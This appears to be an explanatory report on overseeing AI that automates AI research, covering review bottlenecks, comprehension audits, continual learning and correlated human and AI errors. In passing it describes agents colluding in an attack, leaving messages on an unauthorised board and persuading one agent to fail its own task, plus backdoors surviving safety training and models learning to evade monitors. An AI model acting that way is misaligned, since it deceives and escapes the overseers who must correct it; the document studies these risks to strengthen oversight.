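In AI research, a fault that reviewers miss can affect the next model. Bodkin and colleagues point out that such flaws may be hard to detect and costly to repair, since the developer may have to retrain the model. Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. "Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. None of the work Anthropic measured was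 fully autonomous, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. But Bodkin and colleagues observe that the definition doesn't require the person who approves the work to understand it.

Automating research can narrow the oversight gap. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time to check results, and AI can help them develop tools for checking faster. Chan and colleagues compare this with earlier advances in programming languages, which let people write more complex software without handling every machine instruction, while the software still did roughly what they intended. They also note that researchers may use the time they save to make AI more capable, which gives them more to oversee.

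It can also widen the gap. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of the code that they need to spot errors. Time pressure may make them careless. If the staff shrinks drastically, a handful of people may decide whether to build and release dangerous systems, with few colleagues able to object.

*Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian report on an internal Anthropic study, describes technical teams that were still growing, so the number of people available to check work was not shrinking. But the total working time of the company's agents overtook that of its staff in March 2026, and by August the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. The agents' hours measure computing and tool use, not useful work. Still, Anthropic estimated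 that reading everything these agents produced could take over half the working week in some teams.

Waiting for people nevertheless slows the agents down. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Without the wait, they could do up to five times as much in the same time, even if the models got no faster. To get this gain, a company has to let its agents proceed without asking.

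The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* connects the problem with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take nearly all the time. Suppose a change to a program takes nine hours to write and one to review. An AI that writes it instantly makes the process ten times faster, and any further gain has to come from faster review. According to the article, human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

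In public software projects, human reviewers have commented less per line of code as output has grown. Bodkin and colleagues studied over 2,000 repositories from AI developers and other organisations with notable AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% for the rest.

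Multiplying these figures gives between 1.0 and 1.3. This is a rough calculation because the figures cover somewhat different sets of changes, but it suggests that reviewers wrote about as many comments per contributor as before, or slightly more, and spread them over almost three times as much code. The decline doesn't prove that people were reading less carefully, because cleaner code would also attract fewer comments. The proportion of changes that received some human review held steady at about 80% where there was no sign of AI use.

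Faster research also leaves less time to check each new model. In November 2026, METR reported on its 11-week examination of Anthropic's work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated from test scores that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Human researchers remain in control and mostly use AI as an assistant. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times and its best guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

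Rodriguez argues that each generation will arrive sooner and leave less time to verify the last one. If a new model arrives every three months instead of every six, for example, a six-week safety evaluation fills about half the interval instead of a quarter. The company could still wait for the result, but it would give up twice as large a share of its progress. How soon this will become a serious problem is uncertain, because outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate of the cause. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the company's many redactions make checking harder, but defends them by arguing that the details could help others accelerate too.

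### Comprehension audits

Since nobody can read everything, Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it. An independent auditor chooses a contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. The contribution may consist of hundreds of agent runs. The auditor studies it and then, at short notice, questions the people who directed and accepted the work in a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. Those being questioned may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers.

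The railway's engineers would have to explain, for example, why the wear model treats a missed inspection as a clean one, and show that they knew this when they approved the package. At least one of them must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. The auditor expects them to understand thoroughly the design, how the software behaves and how the team made its decisions, and to know the findings well. Nobody has to explain what goes on inside a neural network beyond what the field already knows.

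The contribution passes, passes with conditions, or fails. If it fails, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on it, including for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. Repeated failures can lead to the unit's right to release anything being suspended. Individuals face no punishment, partly so that they have less reason to hide what they don't know.

The formula used for reviewers in the invented company also applies to the audits, but here *f* is the fraction of contributions that nobody adequately understands. If *f* is 25%, auditing 17 randomly chosen contributions gives a 99% chance of finding at least one that nobody adequately understands. If *f* is 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. These numbers are manageable because the audits look for a widespread loss of understanding. They would be no better than random reading at finding a single disastrous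 contribution.

No AI company has yet tried the method. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the work of bringing the auditors in. They concede that if the pilot found no problems, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too weak to reveal that they didn't. Auditors who depend on a company for money or access may also hesitate to fail it, and competing companies may lower the standard.

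Even a reliable audit would leave a large risk, because it doesn't require a team to explain its model's internals. A team can understand its training method thoroughly and still produce a model with dangerous propensities. But an audit can show whether people understood what they approved or merely signed off on it, which few other measures can. For instance, the counts of human interventions that companies publish include people who keep asking for another attempt until the program works.

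### How companies supervise more than they can read

Oversight does not require someone to read everything. The chief executive of a company with 30,000 employees reads almost nothing they write, and that does not mean the company is out of control. But companies rely on other safeguards, and not all of them carry over to AI, so the volume of AI work may be more than an ordinary management problem.

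A company with 30,000 employees and one supervisor for every ten has 3,000 people who see the work firsthand and mostly know how to do it. The invented company has 100 reviewers for 30,000 agents. It could hire 2,900 more, but people take years to train, while the number of agents can grow as fast as the supply of chips. In the long run, the company will probably have to use AI systems as supervisors, which leaves open who will oversee those systems.

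It is also hard for anyone in a large company to recruit hundreds of employees for a serious crime, because any of them might refuse or inform a manager. But about 700 of OpenAI's 1,200 agents joined the July attack. Mother Jones describes one agent that tried to delay, but the others apparently persuaded it to run an experiment that would make it fail its own task. One incident doesn't show how agents behave in general, but it gives a company little reason to rely on its agents to check one another.

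Human misconduct also tends to take time. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, hid his losses for more than two years before they ruined Barings Bank in 1995. Bank staff and auditors missed many chances to find them, so human organisations also fail to catch rare disasters. With fast software, there may be no such delay between the first mistake and the damage.

Another safeguard that companies use carries over much better. They require a second signature before a clerk can transfer all their money, so they can leave most of the clerk's work unread. The invented company could likewise let its agents do reversible work freely and require human approval for anything irreversible. If one action in 100,000 is irreversible, there are 300 a day, so each of the 100 reviewers has three to consider and more than two hours for each. This removes the sampling problem for actions the company correctly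 classifies as irreversible, but not for irreversible actions it fails to recognise as such.

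## Learning and memory after training

An engineer who has once seen a culvert flood will plan repairs with that in mind for the rest of her career. The railway's AI system can also take the flood into account if someone mentions it, and may use the fact more thoroughly than she would. But the job doesn't change the system's weights, so on the next job it can use that fact only if a person or a program puts it back into its context.

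Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves for a given amount of experience. In-context learning is improvement from material in the context, such as a few worked examples, while the weights stay the same. Continual learning is acquiring lasting knowledge and skill during use, after the main training has ended. Today's AI systems are very good at in-context learning, but most of what they keep from one job to the next is in notes and files that they must reread.

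### Learning from a few examples

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, published by Brenden Lake and colleagues in 2017, became the standard account of the human advantage in learning. One of its examples is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. A deep-learning system had trained on about 924 hours of play, while the professional gamer it was compared with had practised for two hours. Lake and colleagues attributed the difference to what people bring to a new task, including an intuitive grasp of physics, other minds, and cause and effect.

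Current models routinely learn from a single example when it is in their context. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) quotes the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who wrote in 2002 that there were principled reasons why neural networks could not explain such learning. Training is still far less efficient than human learning, since, as Rothschild notes, AI systems train on vastly more data than any human encounters. Models learn quickly in use partly because they were trained on so much data. For an overseer, how efficiently a model learns in use is usually a more pressing concern than how efficiently it learns in training, because it determines how soon the system becomes good at something that nobody tested.

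ARC-AGI-3, the interactive test from ARC Prize, measures this kind of efficiency with small games the player has never seen. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo, and a way to select a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or what counts as winning, and the games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The first level is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

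The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful human took *h* actions to finish a level on first contact and the AI system took *a*, the system's score for that level is:

*S* = (*h*/*a*)²

A cap keeps one unusually short solution from distorting the total. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs four times as many gets about 6%. Only moves in the game count, and the system can reason between them with no time limit, so the test measures how much experience it needs, not how much time or computing.

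Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total, so a system that finished only the first level of every such game, as efficiently as a person, would score about 6.7%. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize reported that humans could solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

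By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard set-up. With a different set-up, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the organisation had expected action efficiency to remain a difference between people and machines.

So people have lost the advantage that Frostbite illustrated, at least in games like these. Most of the games take a few minutes, follow fixed rules and have a definite end, unlike ongoing work such as scheduling a railway's maintenance. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also argues that the scores depend on perception, not planning. *ARC-AGI-3* gives some evidence against this. In a version of one game, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% when researchers supplied software with a handcrafted strategy,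 so it could evidently read the grid. With the same software, it still scored 0% on another game.

### Memory outside the weights

ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's own method of managing context. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With OpenAI's method, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, the software also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long. At the "high" setting for reasoning effort, the adapter raised the score from 54.8% to 99.9% with no change to the weights. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning effort, 34 points more than at maximum effort without the adapter.

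The threefold gain that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar cause. The standard set-up at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record reached 175,000 characters. An overseer who knows exactly which weights are running may therefore know rather little about what the system can do.

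In the standard set-up, ARC Prize could read Astra's notes, which used the model's own terse notation, such as "retract10 to2". The higher-scoring adapter preserves a reasoning state that ARC Prize can't see. Companies still have strong reasons to prefer the adapter, because its 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run, and it was roughly 3.7 times as fast on the games that both set-ups solved. Memory could therefore weaken observation, the first step of oversight, because the less visible kind works better.

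### Skill without learning

A system that forgets everything between jobs can still be an expert. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) distinguishes learning from competence. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly and an expert intelligent because she performs well. The two nearly always go together in people, but if a drug stopped a brilliant scientist from forming long-term memories, she would still be brilliant at solving problems. AI developers routinely separate learning from competence by training a system, releasing it as fixed software, and improving it later with data pooled from many copies.

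A system that stops learning after training can be superhuman at its task and as stable as any other program. Drexler thinks that people who overlook this make AI seem harder to control than it has to be. They treat skill as if it required continual learning, which would make any highly capable system changeable and therefore potentially unstable.

This suggests an argument that fixed weights help oversight. It has three premises:

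1. The system that people tested stays the system in use.
2. It forgets between tasks, so nothing it picks up on one job affects the next.
3. Developers can correct a fault centrally, by repairing one set of weights and replacing every copy.

Employers get none of these advantages with human employees. A contractor who behaved well in his first month may grow careless in his second year, or remember which checks the engineers skip. If the premises hold, an AI system is easier to oversee in these respects than a person of the same ability.

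### Does the tested system stay the same?

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, explains why testing relies on the first premise. An evaluator tests a model and writes a report, which is useful because users get the same model that the evaluator tested. With fixed weights, this remains true until the next update.

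A model's weights usually stay fixed after release, but the whole system that people use can still change. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three levels at which this can happen. The system can accumulate information within a session, write to an external store that it reads in later sessions, or change its weights. The first two are already widely used, and either can alter what the system does.

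Suppose the railway's system keeps a notes file. In its second month, it finds that one depot's database often loses inspection records, so it writes a note to treat missing inspections there as clean, which is correct for that depot. Four months later, an instance working on a different depot reads the note and wrongly applies it to that depot's records, so the engineers get a wear model that hides skipped inspections. They had tested the system with an empty notes file, so their tests could not have revealed this problem.

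Testers could start with a full file instead. But *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expresses doubt that they could construct a realistic one. Months of real work produce notes that depend on one another and on what happened at the time, and reproducing them would take months. The post expresses cautious optimism about systems whose notes are text and whose behaviour can't stray far from that of the tested version.

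Frequent retraining makes oversight harder, because each update replaces the system that people tested. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes models that were deliberately trained to be fragile. They did well on safety tests but became much less safe after a single small adjustment of their weights on harmless data, and they were still less safe after hundreds of adjustments. Ordinary models may be much sturdier. The experiment shows only that good behaviour before an update doesn't guarantee good behaviour after it, so developers have to test again each time.

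### Does it forget between tasks?

Forgetting makes a model easier to oversee. An instance that starts with no memory of earlier sessions can't resume a plan from last week, and engineers can put the same question to two fresh instances without either knowing the other's answer.

Developers are removing this protection because customers dislike assistants that keep repeating a mistake after being corrected. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, which introduces the same series of LessWrong posts, counts the instruction files that coding agents read at the start of each session as an early form of continual learning. Agents with fixed weights can also leave messages for each other, as OpenAI's did on their unauthorised board in July.

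Messages can pass on goals as well as facts. Until recently, if a model reasoned its way to an odd conclusion about what it should be doing, that conclusion was lost when the chat ended. With a shared memory, other instances may read it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* reports Alex Mallen's argument that a desire for long-term influence is especially likely to spread this way, because an instance that has it also has a reason to pass it on. In the closest existing cases, the spread is indirect. Some chatbot personas have induced users to post prompts online that recreate the persona elsewhere. These cases show that a persona can spread without any change to the weights, but they don't show that an agent doing a task would try to spread one.

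Forgetting also hinders oversight. If the software has discarded the reasoning behind a decision, the system can't accurately explain that decision afterwards, however honest it is. Memory in plain language also gives the engineers something extra to inspect. They can search a notes file for "missing inspections" and delete the entry, which they can't do with a contractor's recollections. An overseer should therefore want memory that people can read, limit and erase, rather than no memory.

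### Can developers correct faults centrally?

A developer can easily replace every copy of a model if it runs all of them, but not if customers have downloaded the weights. Either way, it first needs a repair that works. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes three successive safety repairs to Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, for toxic language, bias, and compliance with harmful requests. None of the three training strategies tested preserved all the earlier repairs while adding the new ones. Newer, larger models may do better, but the difficulty is general, because the same weights serve many purposes and a change for one can disturb another.

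Some faults also persist after attempts to correct them. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) cites experiments in which hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into a model survived later safety training. It also cites work on traits that pass from one model to another through generated data that doesn't visibly express them. A developer that trains each model partly on the output of the last could therefore spread a fault centrally as efficiently as a correction.

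Repairing the weights does not fix a bad note in the railway's file, and the developer may not know the file exists. The railway can delete the note, but only if someone realises that the note is causing the problem.

The argument from fixed weights is therefore weaker than it first appears, but it is still true that engineers can restore the system they tested by erasing all its notes, as long as the weights have not changed. This is one way an overseer can handle a fault without understanding it.

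### Attempts to make learning last

How long developers will keep weights fixed depends partly on whether a model's written notes can substitute for learning in its weights. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that they cannot. He imagines a line of students who have never touched a saxophone, each of whom plays for one session and leaves written notes for the next. However long the line, no student will play well at the first attempt, because at some point the experience has to accumulate in a brain. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* presents the opposing case that large contexts, good retrieval and clever management of both might be enough for any practical purpose, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings.

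GPT-6 Astra's results favour the second view for tasks that a system can describe compactly, but they don't settle the question for skills that take years to learn. Patel's analogy may mislead in the other direction, because an AI system that reads the notes has already trained on an enormous range of similar work, which makes it more like a clarinettist than a beginner.

The main technical obstacle to changing the weights is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge. Brains seem to avoid it by dividing the work. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and largely separately from one another, while the neocortex changes slowly. Google's Nested Learning, published in 2025, partly borrows this idea by updating different parts of a network at different rates. The prototype did better than standard designs on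 several language tests, but in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, IBM engineer Gabe Goodhart says the results do not resolve the problem of forgetting.

Work from 2026 shows modest progress. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) studies assistants that write facts from their users into their weights. The updates lowered accuracy by three to four percentage points on facts that nobody had meant to change, and a model that chose what to learn by how surprising it was could absorb falsehoods. The paper describes retrieval from documents as the safer default for facts that change often, need a traceable source or may have to be removed. In November, Faisal's *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (2026) reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited them itself and gained 6.6 points on 490 new mathematics problems. The edit was useful but far more limited than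 learning a trade, since it weakened a pattern associated with running out of space before finishing an answer.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies a problem with updating a released model that is separate from forgetting. The model gradually acquires test reports, safety reviews and outside approvals that all refer to one particular set of weights, so changing the weights invalidates those documents. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning while the released file stays the same. This might satisfy an auditor who checks the file, but it shouldn't satisfy one who cares about behaviour, because what the model learns will change its behaviour even if the file is unchanged.

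Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that developers would solve continual learning satisfactorily in 2026. The results above fall well short of that. But developers have strong commercial reasons to pursue continual learning, so an overseer planning for decades should treat fixed weights as a feature of current products, not a permanent difference between people and machines.

### If continual learning succeeds

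If a model kept learning after release, testing before release would be the first safeguard to become less reliable. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from whether users seem satisfied. Some users object when it refuses to help with an attack on software, and many of them are security professionals. The assistant gradually learns to treat objections as a good reason to comply. After six months it refuses much less often than it did in its safety tests, although nobody attacked the assistant itself. Its safety training was stored in the same weights as everything else, and nothing prevented later learning from changing it.

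An attacker could produce the same result on purpose. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) warns that a model which absorbs new information quickly is easier to steer toward false or harmful beliefs. Even if developers had removed dangerous material from the training data, the model could learn it during use, perhaps one harmless-looking piece at a time. Automated monitors would also lose accuracy as the model changed, because developers calibrate them on the released version. If the model could also learn from a monitor's verdicts, it would in effect be training to evade the monitor.

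If each customer's copy of a model learned from its own work, the copies would diverge, and testing one would reveal less about the others. A regulator could then no longer approve a model by name. Lawfare describes this as the most obvious challenge to rules that treat models as identifiable products with fixed capacities. Patel suggests monthly or quarterly inspections instead of a single one before release.

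Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study how a system changes as well as how it starts. Evaluators would run copies through long simulated deployments, pausing the learning at intervals to measure what each copy can do and tends to do. This is sensible, but it could easily miss a rare kind of drift. Suppose one copy in 50 eventually settles into a dangerous pattern. Testers who run 20 independent trials would have about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of never seeing it. They would need 149 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and each trial might have to simulate months of work. The simulations would also have to resemble real use closely enough to cause the same drift.

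Developers could make a system that keeps learning after training easier to oversee by limiting how far it may move from its tested state, logging what it learns, and building in a way to pause or reverse the learning. None of these methods is mature. Reversal is the most valuable for oversight because it would let engineers return to a version they trust.

But the engineers may not want to go back to an earlier version. Patel compares switching to another AI model, once models learn on the job, with dismissing an employee who has months of knowledge about the organisation. The railway would lose similar knowledge by restoring last year's version. If the system has spent three years learning about every depot, culvert and work crew, the engineers could still restore the version they tested, but that version would contain no information about their railway.

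## Whether people and AI systems make different mistakes

The railway's engineers will probably want a second check before they approve the package. Suppose each checker misses 10 in every 100 faults and either can raise the alarm, so a fault gets through only when both miss it. If they miss faults independently, 1 fault in 100 gets through (0.1 × 0.1). But if they always miss the same faults, 10 in 100 still get through, and the railway has paid for a second check that finds no additional faults.

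Correlated errors are mistakes that two judges make on the same items more often than chance would produce. A common measure is the correlation coefficient *φ*, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always fail together. If each checker misses a fraction *p* of the faults, the fraction that both miss is:

*p*² + *φp*(1 − *p*)

If two checkers each miss 10 faults in 100 (*p* = 0.1), 4.6 in 100 get past both when the correlation between their misses (*φ*) is 0.4, and 6.4 when it is 0.6. A second checker as good as the first can therefore add rather little, and a worse one may add more if it misses different faults.

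Complementarity means that a human and an AI judge better together than either does alone. Much human review of AI depends on it, because a reviewer who is less accurate than the system, and wrong wherever the system is wrong, can only make the results worse.

### What a perfect selector could gain

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, looked for complementarity in tasks that resemble oversight. They assembled 3,957 questions from eight datasets, on matters such as whether an AI's message to its manager is deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe task, and whether an agent's record shows sabotage. They recruited 416 raters online, who gave 35,613 judgements. Three people answered each question without help, and three more answered it with each of two kinds of AI assistance. They treated each group of three as a committee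 and took its most common answer as the committee's.

Let *A* = 1 when the AI answers a question correctly and *H* = 1 when the human committee does. Shi and colleagues define two quantities:

- Opportunity: *Ω* = Pr(*H* = 1, *A* = 0), the share of questions on which the committee could correct the AI.
- Risk: *R* = Pr(*H* = 0, *A* = 1), the share on which the committee would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

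A perfect selector would pick a right answer whenever the AI or the committee had one, so its accuracy would be Pr(*A* = 1) + *Ω*. That is *Ω* higher than the AI's accuracy and *R* higher than the committee's. The AI is the better judge exactly when *R* is larger than *Ω*, so the selector's gain over the better judge is min(*Ω*, *R*).

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range model from Anthropic, was right on 65.3% of the questions, and the unassisted committees on 62.5%. Their answers divide as follows:

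| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

People were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of questions (the opportunity), or about 500 questions, while the model was right and people wrong on 15.5% (the risk). A perfect selector, which picks the right answer whenever either has it, would raise accuracy from the model's 65.3% to 78.0%. If people and the model had made their mistakes independently, the opportunity would have been 21.7% (0.625 × 0.347), so the overlap in their errors reduced it by about two-fifths.

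The gain on everyday work is probably smaller, because Shi and colleagues chose datasets with room for improvement, keeping only those on which a screening model scored below 70%. They rejected several tests of AI monitoring because models already scored about 96%.

### When the second judge is another AI

Companies that can't hire enough reviewers will often use a second model instead. On Shi and colleagues' held-out test questions, the correlation between errors (*φ*) was 0.60 for Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but 0.41 for people and a model. A selector that always chose the correct answer when one was available would reach 74.9% accuracy with the two models and 78.1% to 79.1% with one model and the human committee. The committees were slightly less accurate than Gemini on these questions, yet they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

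If these correlations applied to the railway's two checkers, 4.7 of every 100 faults would get past both checkers if the second were a human, and 6.4 if it were another model. That is a worthwhile difference, but both figures are far above the 1 in 100 that two independent checkers would miss.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined overlap between models more broadly. They started from a measure called error consistency. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on whether they are right or wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1²), so raw agreement exaggerates their similarity. Error consistency takes the observed agreement *c*ₒ and the chance agreement *c*ₑ, and calculates how much of the possible excess over chance actually occurs:

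*k* = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ)/(1 − *c*ₑ)

If the two models agree on 91% of questions, *k* is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure so that two different wrong answers no longer count as agreement. Their version also uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

The researchers then asked nine models to mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family as right, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the smaller model scored 41% and Llama 51%.

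Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. If it continues, AI checkers will share more blind spots just as people come to depend on them. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the tests were multiple choice. Sonnet and Gemini, which are newer, still overlap considerably, with a correlation of 0.60, though a single pair can't show whether the overlap is growing.

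Differences between models also help in training. Goel and colleagues used small models to label examples for larger ones, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved most when its mistakes had differed from the small model's. This gives a company that wants independent checks a reason to prefer a monitor unlike its agents, even if that monitor is somewhat less accurate.

### Mistakes that people do not expect

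Training rewards any rule that gives the right outputs on the training examples, even if it isn't the rule the developers intended. In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues named this shortcut learning. A shortcut works on familiar data but fails when circumstances change. In a 2018 case, a network that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from, partly from the metal markers that staff place on the patient. Pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than at another, so this helped with images from those hospitals but not from elsewhere.

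The railway could create a similar problem without noticing. If its inspectors lay a ruler beside every crack they photograph, a system trained on those photographs may learn to detect rulers instead of cracks. It would do well in any test that used the inspectors' pictures but miss cracks in pictures from a camera mounted on a train. No engineer would make that mistake, so none is likely to check for it.

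More recent models train on far more varied material, which removes many crude shortcuts, but some of their errors still seem to come from such shortcuts. In one group of questions from Shi and colleagues, an AI trading agent receives insider tips, buys shares and reports to its manager, sometimes disclosing the tips and sometimes hiding them. Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest reports deceptive that people judged correctly, while the reverse happened with only two. Sonnet also caught every deceptive report that people caught, plus four that they missed. Treating any insider tip as a sign of deception would produce this pattern, but Shi and colleagues did not test which rule Sonnet followed, so other explanations are possible.

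On the household robot questions, people and Sonnet differed in the other direction. Among short tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have carried out, and Sonnet refused two that people would have allowed. People were also more likely than Sonnet to refuse safe tasks.

People take shortcuts too. One dataset asks raters to mark each of several statements about a culture as true or false, and in 93% of cases exactly one is true. When Sonnet marked more than one as true and people disagreed, people were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times. They may have known more about the culture, but they would have done almost as well by assuming that only one statement was true.

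### Knowing when the model is wrong

A real selector can't tell which answer is right, so it needs some sign of which to trust, and the obvious one is the model's own confidence. A model is well calibrated if it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, and likewise at every other confidence level. Calibration alone doesn't help an overseer decide what to check. A model that is right 65% of the time and always reports 65% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

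The selector also needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. Researchers often measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

An AI checker's confidence was a good guide in a fact-checking experiment. For *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a checker that searched the web and judged each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. They ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed with its majority verdict as its confidence. The checker was right on 87.7% of sentences, and a majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%.

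On the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, however, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Handing just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy by only 1.6 points, to 89.3%, because those sentences were only 14.6% of the total. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, so it might work less well on new ones.

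*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach more widely, comparing GPT-5-mini with more than 420 raters on 1,886 questions from nine sources. The model beat the raters' majority vote by 19 points, and people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Selecting answers by confidence added only 0.4 points, a gain the study was far too small to distinguish from zero. On the questions about deception, the model's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.50, so it was no help in deciding which answers a person should check.

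Shi and colleagues had somewhat better signals. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, method of rescaling it, and pairing of people with a model. They picked the best selection rule for each combination after seeing the test results, which makes the rules look better than they are, but accuracy still averaged 0.3 points below that of the better judge alone. Some rules did help. With all the test questions pooled, choosing between Sonnet's answer and the unassisted committee's by which had more agreement behind it raised accuracy from 67.0% to 67.9%. A perfect selector would have reached 79.1%.

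Rescaling made the models' confidence match their accuracy better on average, but the match was much worse within individual datasets, where confidence was still off by 14 to 18 percentage points. The error within a dataset is the relevant one for an overseer, who usually faces one kind of work at a time. Asking a model the same question repeatedly also fails to reveal some errors. On 39 unsafe household tasks, people were right but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so the selector kept Sonnet's answer.

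Work can also be assigned by subject. Xu and colleagues found that people were better at noticing social manipulation and everyday fraud, while the AI was better at finding sabotage inside routine technical work. Shi and colleagues wrote these patterns into instructions for a language model, which then decided whether a person or the AI should answer each question. The results were no better than leaving every question to the AI. On three datasets about deception and unsafe actions, where an overseer would most want human judgement, this method and selection by consistency each missed about 59% of the available human corrections. On the other five datasets, both missed only 3% or 4%.

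### How assistance makes people's mistakes more like the AI's

The engineers' abilities include what they can do with their tools. AI help ought to make an overseer do better, but it can also pass on the AI's errors. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, raters who saw an AI checker's reasoning and verdict did better when the checker was right and worse when it was wrong. Those who saw only its search results and selected quotations improved from 71.3% to 79.3% when it was right, and did no worse when it was wrong.

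A majority vote of raters who saw this evidence raised accuracy over all 1,918 sentences to 91.3%. Part of the gain may have come from practice, because some of these raters had taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, practised raters without any help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%, and showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the checker's full reasoning, ratings and confidence now made them less accurate than they were without help.

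Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help designed to avoid such deference. In one, Sonnet gave up to three possible answers with short reasons, in random order and without stating its confidence. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

Neither worked as intended. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with the list of answers. On questions it got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points. Overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 62.5% to 61.7%. But the share of all questions that the committees got right and Sonnet got wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%, so a perfect selector between their answers would reach only about 72.4%. With Gemini's help, overall accuracy rose by two points, which a company tracking only that figure would have recorded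 as an improvement, even though accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

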